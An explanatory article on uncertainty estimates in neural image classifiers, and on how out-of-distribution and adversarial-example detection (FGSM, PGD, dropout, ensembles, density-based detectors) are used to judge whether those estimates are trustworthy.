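# Using out-of-distribution and adversarial example detection to judge whether uncertainty estimates are trustworthy

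## What uncertainty estimates are and why detection is used to test them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a medical scan "healthy" or "diseased". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match labelled examples. An uncertainty estimate is a number that a model gives with a prediction to indicate how uncertain the prediction is.

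A hospital could use a model's uncertainty estimates to send doubtful scans to a doctor and let the model handle the rest, but if the estimates are bad, this does harm because errors go through marked as safe. The estimates are hard to check because ordinary datasets don't record how uncertain a model should have been. Researchers usually use a detection test instead, in which they mix ordinary inputs with ones that have been tampered with or come from an unfamiliar source, and check whether the estimated uncertainty is higher on the unusual inputs.

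### Why a high class probability is not enough

A network for $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax outputs form a probability distribution, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, call it a mistake to read the largest one as the model's confidence. In their two-class example, the training data occupy a narrow band of the input line. Outside the band, the fitted function continues its trend, and far from the data its value is so large that the softmax assigns class 1 a probability of 1. Many other functions fit the same data but take different values there, and a single network represents only one of them.

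The problem in the sketch also occurs in ReLU networks, which set negative intermediate values to zero. These networks are piecewise linear, so as an input moves away from the data in a straight line, the scores eventually grow in proportion to the distance. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows that their confidence becomes arbitrarily high far enough from the data. It is less clear how much this matters for real images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) points out that many of these distant inputs are magnified training examples, and argues that the behavior seen in low dimensions may not carry over to deep networks on images.

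Measurements fall somewhere between the two positions. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in *probly*, a software library with a benchmark. A single plain network was highly competitive at picking out the model's likely errors on ordinary images, but ensembles of several networks clearly beat it at picking out images from very different sources. A softmax output does carry information about which familiar inputs are hard, but it is a weaker guide to which inputs are unfamiliar.

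### How models produce an uncertainty estimate

Most remedies start from the functions that a single network leaves out. A Bayesian neural network averages predictions over a distribution of weights $w$ instead of using one set. It begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights before any data, and updates it with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to the posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)$. The prediction for an input $x$ is then an average over the posterior:

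$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so practical methods average over a finite number $T$ of weight settings. The methods differ in how they obtain these settings.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most faithful of these methods and needs the most computation. It treats the posterior as a landscape, places a particle at the current weights and gives it a random push. It then follows the particle's path in many small steps, each of which needs a gradient over the whole training set, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated path. In the long run, the accepted points are samples from the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors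 Really Like?*, ran the method on 512 of Google's TPU chips and report that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Even with this much computation, the samples were an imperfect reference for the true posterior. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, separate runs agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights clearly came from different distributions in different runs.

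Variational inference gives up exactness for speed. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, for instance an independent Gaussian for every weight, and searches the family for the member that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\right)$$

where the first term rewards fit to the data and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. This is the same as finding the member closest to the true posterior in that divergence. A Gaussian has a single peak, however, and the posterior of a neural network has many, so the best member of the family may still be a poor likeness.

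Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's units to zero at each step to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training this way is already a kind of variational inference, in which $q$ is a distribution over networks with random units removed. The user only has to leave dropout on at test time, run the same input through the network $T$ times and average the results. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, question the Bayesian interpretation because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas engineers often set the dropout rate by hand. They think it more plausible to see the passes as an ensemble of networks that share their weights.

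They propose training an ensemble directly. Several networks, five by default, learn from the same data with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their class probabilities. The networks should agree where the data constrain them and may disagree elsewhere. The method isn't defined in terms of a posterior. Even so, when Izmailov and colleagues compared methods that need less computation with their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples, ensembles came closer than standard variational inference did, so whether a method is called Bayesian is a poor guide to how well it approximates the Bayesian average.

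Dirichlet-based models avoid repeated passes. The network outputs $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that define a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, rather than a single set of probabilities. The mean of this distribution, $\alpha_k / \alpha_0$ with $\alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$, is the prediction. The sum $\alpha_0$, called the precision, determines how tightly the distribution is concentrated around the mean. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, wanted a sharp peak at one class for a clear input, a sharp peak at even probabilities for an ambiguous one, and a flat distribution for an unfamiliar one. With two classes, $\alpha = (100, 100)$ and $\alpha = (1, 1)$ both predict 0.5/0.5, so only the precision, 200 versus 2, indicates whether the input is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

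Ordinary training leaves the precision undetermined because the usual loss depends only on the mean. Malinin and Gales therefore train the network to produce sharp distributions on ordinary data and flat ones on unfamiliar data. This works, but it makes any later detection test weaker evidence, because training already included a version of that test.

The idea may not carry over well to large problems. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, illustrate its promise with measurements of three iris species. For a point far from all three clusters, a Dirichlet-based model gave an almost flat distribution, whereas 50 ensemble members and 50 dropout passes gave most of the probability to two of the species. But on ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found that two Dirichlet-based models were among the worst at separating unfamiliar images from ordinary ones.

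### Splitting the total into two parts

An average of 0.5/0.5 can arise in two quite different ways. Every plausible model may output 0.5/0.5, or half of them may be sure of one class and half of the other. To tell these apart, researchers use the entropy $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when the classes are even. With natural logarithms and two classes, the maximum is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The standard split is

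$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty, or predictive entropy, is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, which more data would not remove, and is measured by the average entropy of the separate predictions. Subtracting this average from the total leaves the mutual information between label and weights. This measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and shows in how much plausible models disagree. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain the mutual information as the information about the weights that one would gain from learning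 the true label of $x$. For a fair coin, the best possible model always outputs 0.5/0.5, so its entropy is at the maximum even though another toss would give no information about the weights.

Here is the split for two classes and three forward passes.

| Probability of class A in each pass | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
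| 0.99, 0.01, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the middle row, the passes at 0.99 and 0.01 each have an entropy of 0.056, and the pass at 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693. Their mean is 0.268, and subtracting it from the total of 0.693 leaves an epistemic part of about 0.42. The row above has the same total, so the two rows can't be distinguished by the total alone. For a Dirichlet distribution, the split can be computed directly from the $\alpha$ values. The epistemic part is about 0.002 for $(100, 100)$ and about 0.19 for $(1, 1)$.

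The bottom row shows low uncertainty of both kinds, but the answer can still be wrong because three networks can agree on the same mistake. Neither kind of uncertainty can be negative, so the epistemic part, which is the mutual information, never exceeds the total. Anything that drives the averaged prediction towards certainty therefore also drives the mutual information towards zero.

Other measures can replace entropy here. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, obtain the same kind of split from other loss functions, such as squared error, and argue that the best choice depends on the task. They note that the entropy version has been criticized but is still the most common in classification.

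### Adversarial examples

One kind of strange input for a detection test is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) framed the search for one as a minimisation. Given an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier $f$ outputs that label:

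$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0, 1]^m$$

Later work more often turns this around, fixing the size of the change and maximising the harm:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \eta), y\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the true label $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make. Under the distance $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, an attack may change every pixel at once, but each by at most $\varepsilon$.

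The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximates the solution in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening raises the loss, and the attack changes every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in that direction. These small changes have a large effect because they add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, with $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shift is 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the output by about 0.28. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 and got one network to misclassify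 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so the softmax output alone would have given almost no warning of the errors.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better. This conclusion depends on the gradients being informative, because a model with vanishing gradients can defeat PGD and still be easy to fool by other means.

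Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence, by training networks on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs perturbed within the budget. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% against their strongest attack, and the MNIST figure was above 89%.

Attacking a Bayesian network requires one more decision, because every random pass gives a different gradient. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) follows the advice of the adversarial robustness community and attacks the loss of the averaged prediction, which is the prediction the model reports. The attacker also chooses what to target. Maximising the classification loss gives a label attack, which aims to change the predicted class. Targeting the reported uncertainty instead gives an uncertainty attack, which can push the estimate up or down. An adaptive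 attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence or detector in use.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

Unusual inputs can also arise without an attacker. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates the attributes of an image that determine its class from those that can vary without changing it. A semantic shift changes the class, as when a network for handwritten digits receives a picture of a shoe. A covariate shift changes the other attributes but not the class, as when a self-driving car whose model was trained mostly on daylight video drives at night.

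In symbols, for inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, covariate shift means

$$P_{\text{test}}(X) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X)$$

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as $P_{\text{test}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y)$. Read literally, this includes changes in how common the known classes are. OOD detection tests use a stricter definition, which covers only inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. Both kinds of shift can be near or far. Near cases, such as an unknown breed of dog for a classifier of other breeds, are usually harder to detect.

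The only good outcome for the shoe is to reject it, because no class is correct. The street at night and an adversarial image still have correct labels, so an ideal classifier would get both right and report low uncertainty. If a model cannot classify them, high uncertainty is the next best outcome.

### From missing ground truth to the detection test

A direct check of an uncertainty estimate would compare it with the true value. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) defines this value for epistemic uncertainty as the regret $E^* = T^* - A^*$, where $T^*$ is the model's expected loss at a given input and $A^*$ is the expected loss of the best possible predictor there. The regret is the part of the loss that comes from not knowing the right model. Under the logarithmic loss, the mutual information is a Bayesian model's expected regret under its own posterior.

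Computing the regret requires the true class probabilities at that input, but a standard dataset has only one label per image. From the label "cat" alone, we cannot tell whether 99 people in 100 would have called the picture a cat or only 60. A few datasets, such as CIFAR-10H, include many human labels for each image, which can be used to approximate the true probabilities.

Calibration can be checked with only one label per input. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match long-run frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Checking this doesn't require the true probability for any individual input, because it compares averages over groups. Because of this averaging, a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between inputs. A ten-class model that outputs 10% for every class on every input is perfectly calibrated on balanced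 data, but its uncertainty estimate is worthless for choosing which inputs to reject. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat calibration and accuracy separately for this sort of reason. Calibration on ordinary test data also doesn't show how the estimate behaves on inputs unlike the training data, and it tests only the stated probabilities, not how the model divides its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

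Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore added another test. They argued that a network trained on one dataset should output high uncertainty on a completely different one, because the new inputs lie far from the training data. Training data constrain a network's predictions mainly for nearby inputs. Farther away, networks that fit the data equally well can make different predictions, so epistemic uncertainty should rise, and total uncertainty with it. The same argument extends to adversarial examples if, as Smith and Gal suppose, they lie off the "manifold" of natural images. A sound estimate should then rank both kinds of input above ordinary ones, and researchers treat a score that does so as a good estimate.

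Each step can fail. An adversarial image may differ from its original by only a few brightness levels per pixel, and it is far from obvious that so small a change moves it into a region without data. Even without data to constrain them, networks that share an architecture and a training method may extrapolate in the same way instead of disagreeing. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) caution in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that even new classes do not always produce high epistemic uncertainty. The reported number also depends on an approximation of the true posterior, and this approximation may lose the disagreement or add some of its own. Izmailov and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results do not show that a method approximates the Bayesian average accurately.

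Concluding that a score is sound because it separates the two groups is an even weaker step, since other things can separate them too. If the unfamiliar pictures are brighter than the digits, average brightness might separate them, even though it contains no information about the model. A sound estimate could also separate them poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, while OOD inputs continue to exist. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that whether an input is OOD does not depend on any model, which makes detection a proxy. They still consider its use "justified to some extent", since one expects epistemic uncertainty to be higher on OOD inputs.

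## How uncertainty scores are used to detect adversarial examples

Uncertainty-based detection works only if attacked inputs have high uncertainty, and the usual reason to expect this is geometric. A 28-by-28 image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface in this space, called the manifold. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, for instance by tilting a digit, while moving off it produces an image unlike anything in the training data, even if the change is too small for a person to notice.

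The off-manifold hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argue that moving an image far enough along the manifold changes what it shows, so that a 1 becomes a 7. An attack changes the model's answer while a person still sees a 1, so they reason that it must have pushed the image off the manifold. If so, one could detect attacks by measuring an image's distance from the manifold. But distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look, and models of the density of natural images are hard to scale up. Smith and Gal therefore use epistemic uncertainty, which should rise away from the training data, as a proxy for this distance.

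The hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold can't hold for every model. A classifier can misplace the boundary between two classes on the manifold itself, so that a short step along the manifold causes an error. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, discuss a network that another group trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Even after 50 million training points, an attack that could only move along a sphere still found errors. So Gal and Smith looked for conditions that would rule out adversarial examples both on and off the manifold.

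### When an ideal Bayesian network has no adversarial examples

The theorem is about a two-class classifier that outputs a probability $p$ for class 1. A prediction is confident if $p > 1 - \gamma$ or $p < \gamma$ for some small $\gamma$, such as 0.1. An input counts as adversarial if it lies far from the training data but is still classified confidently, or if a small change takes it from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of the other. An attack that changes the label but leaves the prediction uncertain doesn't count, which suits a detector because it would reject such an input anyway.

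The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that the network fits the training set perfectly and gives the same output under every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged. If shifting a digit sideways doesn't change which digit it is, then getting one training image right means getting all its shifted copies right. The second is that epistemic uncertainty rises quickly enough away from these points. Each of them has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident, and everywhere outside the balls the mutual information must satisfy

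$$I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D}) > H(\gamma)$$

where $H(\gamma)$ is the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities $\gamma$ and $1 - \gamma$.

The proof then treats inputs inside and outside the balls separately. Inside a ball, the output is continuous and the model stays confident in the same class, so no change of input within the ball can switch the class. Outside all the balls, the mutual information exceeds $H(\gamma)$, and so does the total entropy, which is at least as large. With $\gamma = 0.1$ this bound is about 0.33, and a two-class prediction has an entropy above 0.33 only if $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The model is therefore not confident there, and the input isn't adversarial. For the spheres, a network unaffected by rotation would need only one training point from each sphere to classify both perfectly.

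Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove such a network exists and that some architectures cannot satisfy the definition. The first condition excludes the trivial case of a network that rejects everything except its own training images, but nobody can list all the harmless transformations of a real photograph. The theorem depends mainly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming what a detector needs, namely high uncertainty everywhere an attack might lead. The theorem does show that when detection fails, the real network must fall short of at least one of these conditions.

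In one study, researchers built a dataset in which they could calculate the probability density of every image. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, to describe MNIST digits with only two numbers. They then defined a density over those two numbers for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and generated 5,000 training images from it. When they attacked an ordinary network, the density of the images fell as the attack made them adversarial, which is consistent with the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie in low-density regions. A Bayesian neural network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had higher mutual information where the density was lower.

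They attacked both the ordinary network and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network with the momentum iterative method, which had won a 2017 competition. The method takes repeated gradient steps, each keeping part of the direction of earlier ones. Perturbations of up to 0.2 changed the ordinary network's predicted label for 97% of images, compared with 3% for random noise of the same size. For the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network, the figures were 32% and 23%, so the attack did little better than noise. But the attack computed each gradient from a single new sample of the weights, which gives a noisy estimate of the gradient of the averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues later defeated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks on ordinary MNIST by attacking the averaged prediction and allowing larger perturbations.

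Even without an attack, Gal and Smith found "holes" far from the MNIST data where the Monte Carlo dropout passes all agreed but the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples did not. They used these holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. It queries the model at a grid of points on the two-dimensional map, keeps those with low mutual information, and generates images from the ones farthest from any training point. Some of these images are meaningless shapes that the network classifies with high confidence. Smith and Gal suggest that the holes arise because dropout approximates the posterior around only one of its many peaks. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights filled some of the holes.

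### From repeated passes to a decision

A detector based on these ideas works as follows.

1. Run the input $x$ through the network $T$ times with different weights. Smith and Gal used 20 dropout passes and Feinman and colleagues used 50.
2. Average the $T$ sets of class probabilities to get the prediction.
3. Reduce the $T$ sets to one number $s(x)$, the uncertainty score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold $\tau$, and return the prediction only if $s(x) \le \tau$. Otherwise reject the input or pass it to a person.

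The choice of threshold $\tau$ trades false alarms against missed attacks. If an operator sets $\tau$ so that 5% of ordinary validation images exceed it, about 5% of ordinary inputs will raise a false alarm, and the detector is useful only if a much larger share of attacked inputs exceed the same value. Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial input has a higher score than a random negative example, meaning an input that the detector should let through. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

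Rejecting an input doesn't correct the model's error, and an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working may be content with a rejection.

### Entropy, mutual information or variance

Early studies chose the score in step 3 with little discussion. Some used entropy, some used mutual information, and Feinman and colleagues used the variance of the softmax outputs. Smith and Gal argue that the choice matters because entropy is also high for ambiguous inputs. An entropy-based detector would flag a badly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7, even though it lies on the manifold and nobody has tampered with it. Mutual information should stay low for such a digit.

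They tested this by gradually changing one MNIST digit into another, first by moving through the compressed space of an autoencoder, where every intermediate image still looks like handwriting, and then by blending the pixels of the two digits, which produces overlaid digits that don't look like handwriting. Entropy rose along both paths wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly flat along the autoencoder path but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel-blending path. The halfway images for 3,000 random pairs of different digits showed the same difference.

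This is good evidence that mutual information can separate ambiguous images from strange ones on MNIST, provided the autoencoder's images lie on the manifold. It isn't yet evidence about attacks, because an attacker searches for strange images that the network gets wrong, and nobody optimised the double exposures to do that.

Smith and Gal also explain why variance, which has less theory behind it, seemed to work. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability of class $j$ in pass $i$, $\hat p_j$ for its average over the passes, and $C$ for the number of classes. The variance score is

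$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{j} \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_i p_{ij}^2 - \hat p_j^2 \right)$$

and the mutual information is

$$\hat I = \sum_j \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_i p_{ij} \log p_{ij} - \hat p_j \log \hat p_j \right)$$

Now replace each logarithm with the first term of its Taylor series around 1, $\log p \approx p - 1$. Each $p \log p$ becomes $p^2 - p$. The linear parts cancel because the average of $p_{ij}$ over the passes is $\hat p_j$, and what remains is

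$$\hat I \approx \sum_j \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_i p_{ij}^2 - \hat p_j^2 \right) = C\,\hat\sigma^2$$

The leading term of the mutual information is thus the variance times a constant. The approximation is good for some probabilities but inaccurate for those close to 0, because the series is expanded around 1. Three invented cases with two classes and three passes illustrate this.

| Probability of class A in each pass | Total entropy | Variance term $C\hat\sigma^2$ | Mutual information |
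|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first two cases have the same variance, but the mutual information is over nine times larger in the second. Predictions of 95% and 99% for one class leave 5% and 1% for the other, a fivefold difference, and mutual information is sensitive to that difference. The two scores can therefore rank confident predictions differently, which matters for detection because successful attacks usually produce confident predictions.

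Mutual information values are also hard to compare across methods. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), methods define and approximate epistemic uncertainty differently, so its scale and meaning vary. A threshold tuned on a dropout network may therefore be useless for an ensemble.

### How a confident attack lowers every score

Smith and Gal point out that an attack designed only to change the label also tends to lower mutual information, the score they propose for detection. Such an attack lowers the probability of the current class or raises that of another. Because probabilities sum to one, a successful attack tends to put most of the probability on a single wrong class, which lowers the entropy. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so it must be low too. In a two-class problem, if an attack raises the averaged probability of the wrong class to 0.99, mutual information can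 be at most 0.056 nats. At 0.999, the limit is 0.008 nats.

The proof by Gal and Smith uses the same inequality in the other direction. It assumes that plausible models must disagree away from the data, so their average can't become confident there and the attack fails. In a real network, the attacker looks for a point where the sampled weights agree on a wrong answer. If the approximate posterior has such points within the perturbation budget, all three scores are low there. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how much disagreement the approximation has kept, and the holes in dropout's uncertainty are a reason for pessimism.

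Later authors treat the weakness as established. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on protecting vision sensors, notes that adaptive attacks can cause misclassification while keeping confidence high, which significantly limits detectors based on softmax probabilities or entropy.

### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Smith and Gal also compared the scores on photographs of cats and dogs, and reported that only mutual information was useful. But Feng and colleagues found several errors in the code. Once they corrected the errors, rejecting the most uncertain inputs worked no better than rejecting inputs at random, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

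As first published, the experiment used a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Smith and Gal replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and trained these on the cat and dog images. At test time they ran 20 dropout passes. The earlier layers were fixed, so every pass used the same image features, and the predictions could differ only in how the new layers classified them. If an attack on a cat image produces features typical of a dog, there is little room for the predictions to differ.

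They used three attacks: the one-step fast gradient method; the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does; and the momentum iterative method. The negative examples were clean images and images with random noise. The table gives the published AUROC values for $\varepsilon = 5$, a budget presumably measured on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Attack | Entropy, single network | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout | Labels changed, dropout |
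|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| Fast gradient | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| Momentum iterative | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |

An AUROC of 0.07 means that an attacked image had lower entropy than a negative example about 93% of the time, so a detector that flagged unusually *low* entropy would have scored 0.93 and easily beaten mutual information. Smith and Gal thought that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the model, which would give them high entropy and cause false alarms. Attacked images can have lower entropy and higher mutual information at the same time, as the passes of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 do compared with the passes of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 in the invented cases above.

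Even taken at face value, Smith and Gal's results gave limited support to the larger claim. Mutual information was close to chance at detecting the fast gradient attack, and its score fell to 0.50 when they kept only the images whose label had changed. They concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their table the basic iterative attack changed 90% of labels with dropout on and 76% with dropout off. They saw dropout as a crude approximation rather than a convincing defence, and expected better inference to make networks harder to fool.

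### Adding density and hidden features

If low uncertainty can hide an attack, a second signal might reveal it. Feinman and colleagues combined dropout variance with an estimate of how close an image is to the training images of its predicted class. They measured closeness in the last hidden layer, where they expected the manifold to have a simpler shape than in pixel space. For an image $x$ with predicted class $t$, their estimate is

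$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left( -\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of values in that layer, $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. A low value means that the image has few neighbours in the class to which the network has assigned it. A logistic regression, a simple model that weighs the two numbers against each other, then makes the decision. They trained it on examples of the attacks it would face.

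The combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. However, one attack, the basic iterative method, suggests that these figures are not good evidence for uncertainty as a signal. Feinman and colleagues ran this attack in two versions. One stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image, and the other continued well past that point.

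| Dataset and version of the attack | Images with raised uncertainty | Images with lowered density | AUROC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, stops at the first error | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.97 |
| MNIST, continues | 60.7% | 90.5% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, stops at the first error | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, continues | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |

On CIFAR-10, the longer attack lowered the uncertainty of almost every image. This is expected from the bound on mutual information, since the longer attack moves images away from the class boundary into a region where the dropout passes agree. The combined detector still scored 0.95 because the density estimate detected the attack. This was its best score on the dataset, even though uncertainty handled this attack worst, so the 0.95 is not evidence that dropout variance detects adversarial examples well.

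Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) tested more scores in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* and also found that different scores worked better in different cases. They used dropout passes to compute entropy, epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty, and the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty. These scores rose with the strength of the attack only around the point where the prediction began to change. Where the model was confident, closeness to the predicted class worked better. Combining closeness with the uncertainty scores gave AUROC values of up to 0.99.

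Feinman and colleagues did not test their dropout method against an adaptive attack, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon did. Smith and Gal describe the method as a partial exception among the defences Carlini and Wagner defeated, while Feng and colleagues count it as broken.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) relies even less on uncertainty scores. Its detector uses a Bayesian network with a separate Gaussian distribution for each weight. It runs an image through the network several times and records the values in selected hidden layers. For each layer, it computes the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of these values and the distribution for training images of the predicted class. This is the average distance the values of one distribution would have to move to produce the other. A logistic regression on these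 distances then decides whether the image is adversarial.

Against PGD on CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the density estimate of Feinman and colleagues. The random weights seemed essential. When Li, Hsieh and colleagues used an ordinary network with one pass per image, the AUROC for the ten CIFAR-10 classes ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for the Bayesian network. But the detector uses the posterior as a source of varied hidden features and never calculates entropy or mutual information, so its success is not evidence that the network's reported uncertainty is right.

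They also designed an adaptive attack. Attacked images had a wider spread of hidden values than natural ones, so they added a term to PGD that penalises large gaps between the scores of different classes, which narrows the spread in the later layers. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.89, and they judged its performance "not bad". The drop was much larger at a threshold that someone might use in practice. With false alarms limited to 1% of natural images, the detector caught 81.3% of the original PGD images but only 0.2% of the adapted ones. The drop was smaller on MNIST, from 73% to 52%. The attack did not target the detector's decision directly, because the detector's steps are difficult to differentiate, so a stronger attack may exist.

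### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors often look at how a prediction reacts to a disturbance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image, classify the image at each of $n$ positions of the square, and average the entropies:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big[p(y \mid x \text{ with square } i)\big]$$

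This has the same form as the aleatoric term in the usual split of uncertainty, but it uses positions of the square instead of weight samples, so it needs only one ordinary network. The idea is that a clear picture of a truck still looks like a truck when the square hides one corner, whereas an adversarial image depends on a fragile pattern that the square disrupts.

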